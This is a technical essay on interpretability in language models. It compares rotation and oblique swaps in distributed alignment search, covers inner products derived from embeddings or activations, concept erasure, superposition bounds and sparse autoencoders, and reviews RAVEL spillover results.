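*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) notes that the argument fails for a general M. The normalised activation is Mh/|Mh|, which becomes h/|Mh| once the next weights undo M. The original network had h/|h|, so the direction is right but the length is wrong by a factor of |h|/|Mh|. If M doubles the first neuron, that factor is 0.5 for h = (1, 0) and 1 for h = (0, 1). Fixed weights can't correct a factor that changes with the input. Only rotations, possibly combined with a uniform rescaling, give the same factor for every h.

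In practice, many normalisation layers also multiply each neuron by a learned scale, and LayerNorm, the older variant, first subtracts the mean of the neurons. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that subtracting the mean singles out one direction, the vector of all ones, so LayerNorm doesn't commute with every rotation. Ashkboos and colleagues deal with this by moving the mean subtraction and the scales into the neighbouring weights, which gives an equivalent network with plain RMSNorm.

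So ordinary lengths, and with them ordinary angles, are somewhat meaningful in a transformer's residual stream. I think this matters less than it might seem, because the normalisation depends on an activation's geometry only through its length. If M stretched all the activations that occur in practice by roughly the same factor, the function would barely change, but the angles between particular features could change a lot.

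RMSNorm gives us a reason to treat angles in the residual stream as facts about the model, but it doesn't imply that features are at right angles. If two features are 53° apart, a rotation swap still can't move one of them exactly. The small ReLU networks that Geiger and colleagues trained on the equality task have no normalisation layer, so we lack even this reason to treat ordinary angles as meaningful there.

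### An inner product from the output words

If there is little reason to prefer the ordinary inner product, we can compute another from data instead of learning one. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) does this for the last step of a language model. The model turns the text so far into a vector λ. Each word y in the vocabulary has an output embedding γ(y), and the probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). We can multiply all the γ vectors by an invertible matrix A and all the λ vectors by (A⁻¹)ᵀ without changing any probability. Training depends only on those probabilities, so it can't single out an inner product.

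Park and colleagues therefore add the principle that causally separable concepts should be at right angles. They call two concepts *causally separable* if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. For example, language and gender are separable, and their four combinations include "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable. An inner product that puts separable concepts at right angles is called a *causal inner product*.

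Each concept has two vectors in this setting, a read direction and a write direction. For gender, the read direction is the difference between the output embeddings of "queen" and "king", which measures gender in λ. The write direction is the change in λ that makes "queen" more likely than "king" without affecting separable concepts such as language. Park and colleagues prove that the write direction has inner product zero with the read directions of all separable concepts, which is the condition for an exact swap. Under a causal inner product, the read and write directions of a concept become the same vector.

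To estimate the inner product, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing its language tells us almost nothing about its gender. This leads to

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Γ⁻¹ y,

where Γ is the covariance matrix of the output embeddings. Using it is equivalent to *whitening* the embeddings, which means transforming them so that they vary equally in all directions, and then taking ordinary inner products. (The assumption leaves d numbers undetermined. Park and colleagues set them all to 1, and say that they have no principle for the choice.)

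They tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B: 22 from a standard set of word analogies, four changes of language, and the change from common to rare words. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the word pairs pointed in a shared direction much more than random pairs did. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the new inner product, but there was visible overlap among the verb forms and among the languages.

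Writing also worked. They computed the write direction for gender as Γ⁻¹ times the read direction and added it to λ for the text "Long live the". As they added more of it, the model's first choice changed from "king" to "queen", and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five. In a similar test, the write direction for gender raised "queen" relative to "king" but left the preference for "King" over "king" unchanged.

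This is good evidence that separate read and write directions can work at the output layer. Park and colleagues don't study intermediate layers, where researchers usually use DAS to find variables.

### Whitening makes unrelated things orthogonal too

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that the near-right angles would appear anyway. They repeated the analysis of the later paper on hierarchical concepts with categories that shouldn't show the predicted geometry. Words for joy were nearly orthogonal to words for sadness, though one would expect them to point in opposite directions. Made-up categories of random objects (one contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus") gave the same result as real ones, and so did animal categories in a model with untrained output embeddings.

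Their explanation starts with a vocabulary of six words in a space of six or more dimensions. Whitening makes the six vectors exactly orthogonal, so the predicted right angles hold for any categories we invent. Real vocabularies have far more words than dimensions, so the result is only approximate for them, and the explanation relies on the 1/√d rule for random vectors.

We can get a firmer version without assuming that anything is random. Suppose n words have embeddings in d dimensions. After whitening, the n × n table of inner products between all pairs of words is, up to a constant, a projection matrix of rank d. The squares of that matrix's entries sum to d, and the diagonal contributes at least d²/n of the total. The root-mean-square inner product between different words is therefore at most 1/√d times the words' average squared length. In LLaMA-2 7B, with d = 4,096, that is 1/64. The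 bound holds for any embeddings that span the space, so the low average overlap is very weak evidence about what the network has learned.

The pattern of the remaining overlaps could still be informative. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the causal inner product across languages and treats structured departures from zero as real associations between concepts. But these departures need to be compared with a baseline. If a, b and c are orthogonal vectors of equal length, then b − a and c − a have a cosine of 0.5 because a appears in both. Several of the verb concepts in Park and colleagues' test start from the same verb form, and several of the language concepts share a language. If their word lists overlap, some of the visible structure would appear even if the word vectors were unrelated.

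A more demanding test is whether these directions are useful in an application. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) used the whitening to align representations of different languages, and compared it with a control that stretched by the same amounts but in random directions. Across 17 models and four language pairs, the real directions gave no measurable improvement over the random ones. This result covers only one application and doesn't show that the write directions are wrong, but it weakens the case for this inner product as the natural geometry of a language model.

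*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the idea but defines the inner product on the activations, which vary with the input, instead of on the fixed output embeddings.

### Erasing a concept with the smallest change

Research on concept erasure also takes its inner product from the activations. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) look for an edit that stops every linear classifier from detecting a concept, such as gender, while changing the activations as little as possible. They prove that linear classifiers do no better than guessing if and only if all classes have the same average activation, or equivalently, the concept has zero covariance with every neuron.

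For a concept with two values, let σ be the list of its covariances with the neurons. This vector points along the difference between the two class averages, and the edit has to remove it. In the notation for swaps, their solution is

h_new = h − [r·(h − h̄)] σ, with r = Σ⁻¹σ / (σᵀΣ⁻¹σ),

where h̄ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This is the formula for a swap with the average activation as the source. The write direction is σ, and r·σ = 1 as usual. Among all vectors with r·σ = 1, this r gives the measurement r·h with the least variance, so it responds fully to the concept and as little as possible to everything else.

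The two directions coincide only if Σσ is a multiple of σ, as happens when the activations vary equally in all directions. Otherwise the edit is an oblique projection. Earlier methods used orthogonal projections because these move a point to the nearest point in a given subspace. But erasure determines only which direction must be removed, not which subspace the edited activations end up in. Belrose and colleagues prove that their edit is the smallest under every inner product, so the oblique projection is the better choice even when changes are measured by ordinary length.

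This formula can recover the exact oblique swap without any training on swaps. Suppose h = Az, where A is invertible and the feature values in z are uncorrelated. If the concept is feature 1, then σ is a multiple of a₁, and r is the matching multiple of the first row of A⁻¹. For the two overlapping features at 53°, this gives r = (1, −0.75) and w = (1, 0), the same pair that made the exact swap.

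When the features are correlated, the edit also changes feature 2. For example, if both features have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5, the read direction is still exact, but the write direction becomes a₁ + 0.5a₂. Changing feature 2 is correct for erasure, because it would otherwise still contain information about feature 1, but it is an error for a swap.

Later papers give examples of this limit. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) reports that when earlier closed-form methods remove an object or a style, they damage other concepts that are correlated with the target or not orthogonal to it. In *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026), the concept to erase is a vector. In one example, LEACE erases everything because each factor in the data has a small covariance with part of that vector.

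Erasing one feature while keeping another exactly also requires the same minimum amplification as an exact swap. According to *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), an oblique map that does this must amplify some activations by at least 1/sin θ, where θ is the angle between the two features' directions. Orthogonal removal avoids this amplification but shrinks the kept direction to sin θ times its original length.

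### Two covariance matrices

Bau notes that his own group's model-editing methods use input statistics, while Park and colleagues use the output embeddings, and he asks whether the two corrections are the same. If we compute Σ from the activations at the output layer, the two formulas agree only if Σ is proportional to Γ⁻¹, which the derivations don't guarantee.

| Choice of inner product | Write direction for a given r, up to scale | Free parameters for one coordinate | Affected by rewriting h as Mh? |
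|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (rotation) | r | d − 1 | Yes |
| From output embeddings | Γ⁻¹r | d − 1 | No |
| From activations | Σr | d − 1 | No |
| Learned (oblique map) | Any w with r·w = 1 | 2(d − 1) | No |

The two data-based choices look attractive in theory. When we rewrite h as Mh, the covariance matrices change in a way that keeps the swap the same, so the main argument against rotations doesn't apply to these choices. They also fix w once r is known, so a search using them has no more freedom than a search over rotations.

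Their weakness is that they rely on correlations, and the variables of an algorithm are often correlated because one causes another. In the carry example, if both ones digits are random, the first averages 6.3 when there is a carry and 3.0 when there isn't. If the network represents the digits linearly, the write direction σ for the carry includes a shift of 3.3 in each digit. A swap along σ would therefore change the digits as well as the carry, and the model would probably get the ones digit of the answer wrong. Choosing the sums more carefully can't fix this, because the two digits always total at least 10 with a carry and at most 9 without one. DAS has an advantage here because it trains on the outputs after swaps. A swap that also moved the digits would give the wrong answer, so training penalizes maps that produce such swaps.

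## Interference when features outnumber dimensions

The exact swap in the two-feature example used Φ = A⁻¹, but A has no inverse when the number of features n exceeds the number of dimensions d. An invertible d × d matrix produces only d coordinates, so some features can't have one of their own.

When n > d, we normally can't isolate the one feature we want to swap. Isolating feature i takes a read direction r with r·a_i = 1 and r·a_j = 0 for every other j. Such an r exists exactly when a_i lies outside the span of the other directions, and we can get it by rescaling the part of a_i orthogonal to that span. If a_i is a combination of the others, r·a_i is the same combination of zeros, so it can't be 1. With n > d, the other n − 1 directions normally span the whole space, and then no feature has an exact read direction. Swapping more coordinates doesn't help, because a projection that sends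 all of those directions to zero sends everything to zero.

The problem appears when we add a third feature, a₃ = (0.6, −0.8), to the earlier example, where a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The read direction (1, −0.75) still picks up none of feature 2, but it picks up feature 3 with a coefficient of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, compared with 1 for feature 1. A rotation swap along a₁ picks up features 2 and 3 with a coefficient of 0.6 each.

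Writing is easier than reading because, with w = a_i, a swap adds only feature i, however many features there are. The only error is in how much of a_i the swap adds, and this error equals the sum of (r·a_j)Δz_j over all other features j.

### How small the overlaps can be

The *Welch bound* is a lower limit on overlap. Among n directions of length 1 in d dimensions, at least one pair has

|a_i·a_j| ≥ √[(n − d) / (d(n − 1))].

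Shi and colleagues derive the bound from AᵀA, the n × n matrix of inner products between the columns of A. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues sum to n, and at most d of them are nonzero. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is therefore at least n²/d, the value it takes when those d eigenvalues are equal. The squared entries of the matrix have the same sum. Subtracting n for the diagonal leaves at least n(n − d)/d for the n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries, so the largest squared off-diagonal entry is at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)), which gives the bound.

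For n = 16,384 and d = 4,096, the lower bound is 0.0135. It applies to the root-mean-square overlap as well as the largest overlap. Random directions have a root-mean-square overlap of 1/64, or 0.0156, so even a perfect arrangement of four times as many features as dimensions is only slightly better than a random one by this measure.

An overlap of 0.0135 is harmless by itself, but many features may be active together. If 1% of them are, that is about 164 features. If each has size 1 and shifts the measurement in the same direction, the error is 164 × 0.0135 ≈ 2.2, more than twice the size of the feature we're trying to measure. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel, and the typical total is √164 × 0.0135 ≈ 0.17.

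Theorems about linear reading differ in which of these cases they cover. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) consider the worst case, in which one fixed linear map must read every combination of q active features to a given accuracy. A layer width of order q² log n is enough, and one of order (q²/log q) log(n/q) is necessary, so the required width is nearly proportional to q². *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) requires success only with high probability, and finds that a width proportional to q is enough. Interchange intervention accuracy is an average over input pairs, so the high-probability guarantee is closer to what DAS measures. That guarantee is less reassuring if features that occur together also tend to shift the reading in the same direction.

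### The best linear read direction

If no read direction is exact, we can look for the one with the least interference. The derivation below assumes that feature i is uncorrelated with the other features, which may be correlated with each other.

For any r with r·a_i = 1, the measurement r·h is z_i plus interference. Since the two parts are uncorrelated, their variances add. The variance of z_i doesn't depend on r, so the r with the least interference is the one that makes the total variance rᵀΣr smallest, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. It is

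r* = Σ⁻¹a_i / (a_iᵀΣ⁻¹a_i).

To check this, write any other candidate as r* + u. Both have inner product 1 with a_i, so u·a_i = 0. The candidate's variance is

r*ᵀΣr* + 2uᵀΣr* + uᵀΣu.

The vector Σr* is a multiple of a_i, so the middle term is zero. The last term can't be negative, so no candidate does better than r*. (This is the read direction that LEACE uses for erasure, with a_i in place of the concept's covariances.)

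Neuroscientists encountered the same distinction when interpreting brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) call the vector that extracts a signal from the data a *filter*, and the vector that describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement channel a *pattern*. In their simplest example, channel 1 records a signal plus a heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the heartbeat. The best filter is (1, −1), because subtracting channel 2 removes the heartbeat. The pattern is (1, 0), because the signal appears only in channel 1. Someone who used the filter to locate the signal would wrongly conclude that it is present in both channels. They warn that this mistake could lead a surgeon to cut in the wrong place.

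In another of their examples, the best classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, although channel 2 contains no information about the two classes. This weight cancels noise that the channels share. Multiplying the filter (the classifier's weights) by the data's covariance matrix Σ recovers the pattern (1, 0). Solving the same equation for the filter gives a multiple of Σ⁻¹ times the pattern, which is the formula for r*.

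In these terms, r is a filter and w is a pattern, and a rotation swap has to use one vector for both. Haufe and colleagues say this is justified only if the channels are uncorrelated, which hardly ever holds in brain data. (For the two vectors to agree for every feature, the channels also need equal variances, so that Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix.)

### When a rotation is already the best swap

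Superposition can itself produce such a Σ. Suppose all the features are independent with the same variance s², and their directions have length 1 and are spread evenly through the space, in the sense that

AAᵀ = (n/d)I.

The feature directions form a *tight frame* when AAᵀ = (n/d)I. This arrangement has the smallest root-mean-square overlap allowed by the Welch bound. Three directions in a plane, 120° apart, are a simple example. For any tight frame, the covariance matrix is Σ = s²AAᵀ = (n/d)s²I, so Σ⁻¹a_i points along a_i and the best linear read direction, r*, is a_i itself. Reading and writing along a_i is a rotation swap.

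A second derivation shows that writing in some other direction wouldn't help. Score a one-coordinate swap by the expected squared distance between the new activation and the correct one, h_b + Δz_i a_i, with the base and source drawn independently. Let x = |r||w|, the factor by which the swap can amplify a difference. In a tight frame the score is

2s²[(n/d)x² − 2(r·a_i)(w·a_i) + 1].

For a given x, the product (r·a_i)(w·a_i) is at most (x + 1)/2, so the score is at least 2s²[(n/d)x² − x]. This lower bound grows with x, and x is at least 1. The rotation swap along a_i has x = 1 and attains the minimum, so no oblique swap has a lower score.

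With two features in two dimensions, the oblique map was exact because it could read each feature along a direction orthogonal to the other. In a tight frame, the other features are spread evenly across all directions, so reducing a readout direction's overlap with some of them increases its overlap with others.

The remaining error can be calculated from a_i's inner products with all the directions. Their squares sum to a_iᵀAAᵀa_i = n/d, which is 4 in the example with 16,384 features. Feature i contributes 1, and the others contribute 3. If each feature has mean zero, is active 1% of the time, and has variance 1 when active, its overall variance is s² = 0.01. The interference in one activation therefore has variance 3 × 0.01 = 0.03. A swap subtracts one measurement from another, so its error variance is 0.06.

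For an active feature of size 1, the typical error in the swap is √0.06 ≈ 0.24, which may be tolerable. But the feature is usually inactive, and its variance over all inputs is 0.01. The interference has three times that variance, so always guessing zero would give a smaller average error.

Shi and colleagues show that in a tight frame the best linear readout has an error n/d times smaller than reading along the feature's own direction, a_i. This readout is a_i multiplied by d/n, so it has the same direction and the result doesn't favour oblique maps. The error falls because the scaling shrinks every measurement towards zero. When n = 4d, an active feature of size 1 reads as 0.25 on average. This doesn't improve a swap, because r·w = 1 then requires w to be four times as long.

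### When an oblique map does better

Oblique maps have an advantage when some of the other features are more active than others. In the three-feature example, suppose features 1 and 2 have variance 1 and feature 3 has a smaller variance. The table gives the interference variance for three ways of reading feature 1.

| Variance of feature 3 | Along a₁ (rotation) | Along (1, −0.75), ignoring feature 2 | Best read direction | Its interference |
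|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0 | (1, −0.75) | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.14 | (1, −0.61) | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.44 | (1, 0) | 0.72 |

When feature 3 never changes, the old oblique map is exact. When all three features vary equally, the rotation is the best choice, and the old oblique map has twice its error. In between, the best read direction moves gradually from one to the other. The rotation becomes more accurate than the old oblique map once feature 3's variance reaches a third of feature 2's.

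Random directions are also slightly uneven. With 16,384 of them in 4,096 dimensions, reading along a_i leaves an interference variance of about 0.04 under the same assumptions. By a standard result on random matrices, the best read direction lowers this to about 0.03, the same as for a tight frame. This small reduction requires twice as many free parameters.

The gain can be much larger when many features share a common part. Garg and colleagues build an example from directions cᵢ that are all nearly orthogonal. They add one long vector to every cᵢ to get the feature directions, and a different long vector to get the read directions. If these two vectors are three times as long as cᵢ, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, while a feature's read direction has a cosine of only 0.1 with its own feature direction. Linear reading still works because each read direction is almost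 orthogonal to the other features' directions. A rotation swap along feature i's direction aᵢ would fail badly because it would pick up about 0.9 of every other active feature.

This shows that such a geometry is possible, but trained networks may not have it. Garg and colleagues also prove that it requires long vectors. If all read and write vectors have length close to 1 and the errors are small, each feature's read and write directions must nearly coincide, and the directions of different features must be nearly orthogonal. Limiting how much a swap can amplify therefore also limits how far the geometry it handles can depart from this arrangement.

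Correlations among the other features have a similar effect because they concentrate activity in a few directions that r can avoid. Activity in trained language models is probably uneven in this way, since SliceGPT's deletions would otherwise do much more damage.

### The price of cancelling features

A DAS experiment usually uses prompts built from a few templates, so most of a network's features may have the same value in every prompt. These features cancel in h_s − h_b. If only m ≤ d features vary and their directions are linearly independent, an exact read direction exists even though the network stores far more than d features.

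The price is that r becomes longer. For a derivation, suppose the directions are random with length 1. The other m − 1 varying features span a subspace of m − 1 dimensions, which on average contains a share (m − 1)/d of a_i's squared length. Let u be the part of a_i outside it, so |u|² ≈ 1 − m/d for large m. The shortest exact read direction is r = u/|u|², since u·a_i = |u|², and therefore

|r|² = 1/|u|² ≈ 1/(1 − m/d).

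A feature that didn't vary in the training data has a direction unrelated to r, so when it does vary it adds |r|²/d times its own variance to the measurement. There are n − m such features. If the map is later used on text in which all n features vary equally, the total interference is

s²(n − m)/(d − m).

The table works this out for n = 16,384, d = 4,096 and s² = 0.01.

| Features cancelled (m) | Squared length of r | Interference on the template data | Interference when all features vary |
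|---|---|---|---|
| None (rotation along a_i) | 1 | At most 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2,048 | 2 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 3,686 | 10 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 4,055 | 100 | 0 | 3.0 |

Cancelling 1,000 features does little harm. But when m gets close to d, almost none of a_i is left to read, and the interference grows to hundreds of times the feature's variance. This interference would not show up in the template data, because the map is exact there.

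Comparing the formulas also shows that cancelling reduces the total error on a given data set if the uncancelled features have, on average, less than (d − m)/(n − m) times the variance of the cancelled ones. For m = 1,000 this ratio is about a fifth. When n is larger than d, the ratio is always below 1, so cancelling never reduces the total error if all the features vary equally.

The formula for r* makes this tradeoff automatically if Σ comes from the kind of text on which the map will be used. DAS, by contrast, fits an oblique map only to its training pairs. A researcher could get some protection by including varied text in those pairs, or by testing the finished map on prompts from other templates.

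### Reading with a threshold

Networks don't have to read linearly. The ReLU in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues removes some interference that no linear map can.

Shi and colleagues give the smallest example. Two features share one neuron, with directions +1 and −1, so the neuron's activation is h = z₁ − z₂. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network estimates feature 1 as ReLU(h) and feature 2 as ReLU(−h). If only feature 1 is active, h = 1 and the estimates are 1 and 0, both correct. Errors occur only when both features are active, because they cancel and h = 0. For p = 0.01, these estimates explain 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear estimates explain half of it, however rare the features are.

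The three directions 120° apart work in a similar way. Each pair has an inner product of −0.5, so one active feature makes the other two read as negative, and the ReLU sets them to zero. But if all three are equally active, their directions sum to zero and the activation is the same as when none is active. No function of the activation can tell these two cases apart, not even an unrestricted nonlinear alignment map.

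Interference can also be positive. A negative bias removes small positive readings, at the cost of shrinking the real ones.

The tight frame with 16,384 features illustrates how much a threshold could help in a large layer. Suppose active features are either +1 or −1, and the reader rounds a reading a_i·h to ±1 if it is beyond ±0.6 and to 0 otherwise. The interference is a sum of many small terms, so it is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 0.17. An inactive feature then passes the threshold about 0.05% of the time, and an active one misses it about 1% of the time. Rounding reduces the error variance from 0.03 to about 0.0006, which is an R² of 0.94. The best linear reader, which reads along the same direction without a threshold, reaches 0.25.

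This calculation averages over inputs, and the result is different in the worst case. Garg and colleagues prove that when a linear reader has to succeed on every combination of features, adding a bias and an activation function to it doesn't significantly increase the number of features a layer can store.

How much interference a network can tolerate also depends on which errors its loss counts. In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, Roe and Goldstein trained a linear network to pass 100 features through two dimensions, with a loss that counted only the error on one target feature. The network gave almost every feature its own direction, and in the run they show, 31 of the features had the highest output when they were the target. They call these quick experiments and say they aren't confident in the findings. Commenters objected that ignoring false readings on inactive features makes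 the task unrealistically easy. That seems right, since a network has to be able to tell when a feature is absent.

Thresholds make the error of 0.24 in a rotation swap matter less. After any linear swap, r·h_new = r·h_s. If the next layer also reads along a_i, it gets exactly the reading it would have had on the source, including interference, and its threshold filters that reading as usual. Readings of the other features change by only about 1% of the amount written. A rotation swap can therefore produce the right behaviour even when its estimate of the feature's true value is noticeably wrong. It would do worse if the next layer read along another direction, such as one that avoids a common part of all the features.

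### Linear and nonlinear superposition

The features in the toy networks were mostly independent, and interference between independent features is noise. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained similar networks on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia, and the network had to reconstruct that list after compressing it into a smaller layer, with 800 neurons in one example.

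They define a feature as being in *linear superposition* if it overlaps with others and some linear reader recovers it to a chosen accuracy, and in *nonlinear superposition* if only a nonlinear reader can. In the network with 800 neurons, at a threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 were in nonlinear superposition. Because an oblique map is linear, it could not recover most of this network's recoverable words to that accuracy.

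Correlations between features make linear reading possible even when n > d. If the feature values have a covariance matrix of rank d or less, they vary in at most d dimensions, and a suitable linear encoder loses nothing. Interference can then be useful. "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear together, so the network gives them overlapping directions, and the presence of one helps to reconstruct the other. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, with no two of them orthogonal, yet a linear reader recovered the months with an R² of 0.98.

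Useful interference and thresholds can also work together. The network reconstructed "Beatles" very badly when it was the only word present, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". The ReLU and a negative bias suppressed false readings in similar passages without the word.

Training affects which type appears. Filtering out interference requires each feature's direction to have a length of about 1, so the squared lengths of all the directions sum to about n. Linear superposition needs a total of only d. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it favours linear superposition, as does a very narrow layer. Prieto and colleagues note that their setting is deliberately simple, so the word counts are weak evidence of the proportions in a language model.

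Even when a linear map reads a feature perfectly, using it to swap that feature may change others too. Consider two features that always have equal values, stored in one neuron with a₁ = a₂ = 0.71. Then h = 1.41z₁, and r = 0.71 reads feature 1 perfectly. But r·a₁ is only 0.5, because half of the reading comes from feature 2. A swap needs r·w = 1, so w must be 1.41, which is a₁ + a₂, and the swap changes both features. For the same reason, a swap of "Christmas" trained on ordinary text could partly swap "December" too. The formula for r* avoids this by fixing r·a_i = 1, but it no longer guarantees the least interference when feature i is correlated with the others.

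### How sparse autoencoders read features

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one to find its features. It has many more outputs than the activation has dimensions, and training encourages most of them to be zero. In a common form, it computes

ẑ = ReLU(Eh + b), ĥ = Dẑ,

where ẑ is the list of estimated feature values and ĥ is the reconstructed activation. Each row of the encoder E is a read direction, and each column of the decoder D is a write direction. As with an oblique map, the two can differ. They usually do, and Garg and colleagues say this has caused confusion about which of them is the feature's true direction. In their framework a feature simply has both.

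An SAE differs from an oblique map in two ways. It isn't limited to d features, and it applies a threshold after reading. Because it has more outputs than inputs, it isn't an alignment map in the sense that DAS requires, but we can still use it for a swap:

h_new = h_b + (ẑ_i,s − ẑ_i,b)d_i,

where d_i is column i of the decoder and the subscripts s and b stand for the source and the base. This is an oblique swap with a thresholded measurement. In the tight-frame example with features of ±1, and with the correct directions and a reader that rounds, the error variance in the feature's value would be about 0.001, compared with 0.06 for the best linear swap.

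Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show how much a linear method can miss. They created pairs of networks that store the same features along different directions, then used linear regression to predict one network's activations from the other's. The optimal weights include the factor (AAᵀ)⁻¹, the same correction for overlap as in r*. Even so, the predictions worsened as the layers narrowed, which made the networks look dissimilar. They then trained SAEs that have a separate encoder and decoder and keep only the few largest readings. Predictions from the recovered features stayed almost perfect until the layers became too narrow for sparse recovery.

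The encoder still begins with a linear reading, so interference can push a feature past the threshold before that interference is removed. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* makes this point about standard SAEs and proposes an encoder that estimates the features several times. Between estimates, it subtracts the contribution of the clearly active features from the activation. In the tight-frame example, the first pass would get about 10 of the 16,384 features wrong. After the subtraction, only those 10 would still interfere, and the interference variance would fall from 0.03 to about 0.002.

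These figures assume that we know the feature directions, but an SAE has to estimate them from activations. Shi and colleagues cite a result in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations.

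## Spillover measured in language models

A swap can produce the predicted output and still disturb variables that the test doesn't cover. To measure this *spillover* in a real model, a researcher has to repeat the swap on prompts about those other variables and check whether the answers change.

### Swapping one fact about a city

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a set of prompts for this purpose. The prompts cover cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with four to six attributes. A city's attributes are its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

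Suppose we want to swap the continent. The base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of", and the source is a sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city". After the swap, the model should output "Asia". We then make the same swap while the model processes "People in Paris speak", where the output should still be "French".

The *cause* score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the source's value for the target attribute. The *isolation* score is the share of swaps after which the model still gives the base's value when the prompt asks about a different attribute. The overall score is the average of the two.

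Even an unsuccessful swap can score about 50 on this average. A swap that does nothing has almost perfect isolation but a cause score near zero, while a swap that changes every attribute at once has a high cause score but almost no isolation.

Plain DAS trains only on cause, so nothing in its training discourages spillover. Huang and colleagues therefore introduced *multi-task DAS*, which minimises

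L = L_cause + (average of L_isolation over the other attributes).

Each term is small when the model gives the wanted answer a high probability. For the target attribute, the wanted answer is the source's value, and for every other attribute it is the base's own value. Both versions swap k rotated coordinates, and they differ only in their training goal.

The experiments used Llama 2 7B and swapped activations in the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. Huang and colleagues tried k = 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 out of 4,096 dimensions and kept the best. They compared DAS with four other ways of choosing what to copy:

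- principal components, chosen with a linear classifier that predicts the attribute;
- features of a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, chosen in the same way;
- an adversarial probe, which looks for the subspace whose removal most hurts a linear classifier;
- a mask over single neurons, which learns from swaps, as DAS does, and also has a multi-task version.

The table gives the scores on entities that were absent from training.

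| Method | Cause, cities | Isolation, cities | Average, cities | Average, all five kinds of entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 42.2 | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 23.7 | 81.9 | 52.8 | 48.6 |
| Adversarial probe | 46.2 | 51.6 | 48.9 | 48.8 |
| Neuron mask | 61.0 | 52.6 | 56.8 | 52.2 |
| Multi-task neuron mask | 59.9 | 63.8 | 61.8 | 53.7 |
| DAS | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 56.5 |
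| Multi-task DAS | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 | 60.1 |

Plain DAS caused large spillover. After a swap of one city attribute, the model answered correctly about another attribute only half the time. Country was the worst case, with a cause score of 83.8 and an isolation score of 30.1. Multi-task training raised country's isolation score to 82.7 but lowered its cause score to 65.6.

Some pairs of attributes were much harder to separate than others. Country and language tended to change together, as did latitude and longitude, while language and continent were fairly easy to separate. All five methods that learn from labels (the probe, both masks and both versions of DAS) had trouble with the same pairs, so the difficulty probably comes from the model rather than from one particular training objective.

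The sparse autoencoder's high isolation score largely reflects how little its swaps change. Its swaps of a city's language succeeded 5% of the time and left other attributes alone 92% of the time. Across all five kinds of entity, its average score is slightly below that of a swap that does nothing.

On verbs, multi-task DAS also learned a swap that had almost no effect. Plain DAS changed a verb's past tense in 92% of swaps (its cause score), with an isolation score of 12. Adding the isolation term raised the isolation score to 88.4 but lowered the cause score to 1.2.

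Researchers choose how to balance cause and isolation. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) used multi-task DAS to find the language attribute in Llama-3.1 8B, and sampled pairs that test language five times as often as pairs that test the other five attributes. A different ratio would presumably change the mix of cause and isolation, so average scores from two papers are hard to compare unless both papers also report the cause and isolation scores separately.

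### The same test in a larger benchmark

Mueller and colleagues included part of RAVEL in the benchmark that contains the carry task. They used three city attributes and two newer models, and reported a single IIA for each attribute. This number combines cause and isolation, because half of the base prompts are about the swapped attribute and half are about another one. As before, a swap that does nothing scores at least 50.

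Trained masks chose among neurons, principal components or the features of publicly available sparse autoencoders, while DAS learned its own orthogonal directions. The table gives each method's score at its best layer, with Gemma-2 2B first and Llama-3.1 8B second.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 / 83 | 67 / 64 | 70 / 70 |
| Mask over neurons | 71 / 80 | 65 / 59 | 58 / 64 |
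| Mask over principal components | 70 / 74 | 53 / 54 | 56 / 57 |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 72 / 72 | 56 / 57 | 59 / 57 |
| Whole activation | 62 / 62 | 57 / 53 | 56 / 57 |

DAS did best on every attribute in both models. One of the benchmark's main findings was that autoencoder features were no better overall than plain neurons. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the attributes can generally be localised and disentangled, with weaker results for Llama. That conclusion seems generous for country, where the best score is only 14 to 17 points above the score for doing nothing. The higher scores for continent may be partly due to chance, since there are only six continents and two random cities often share one.

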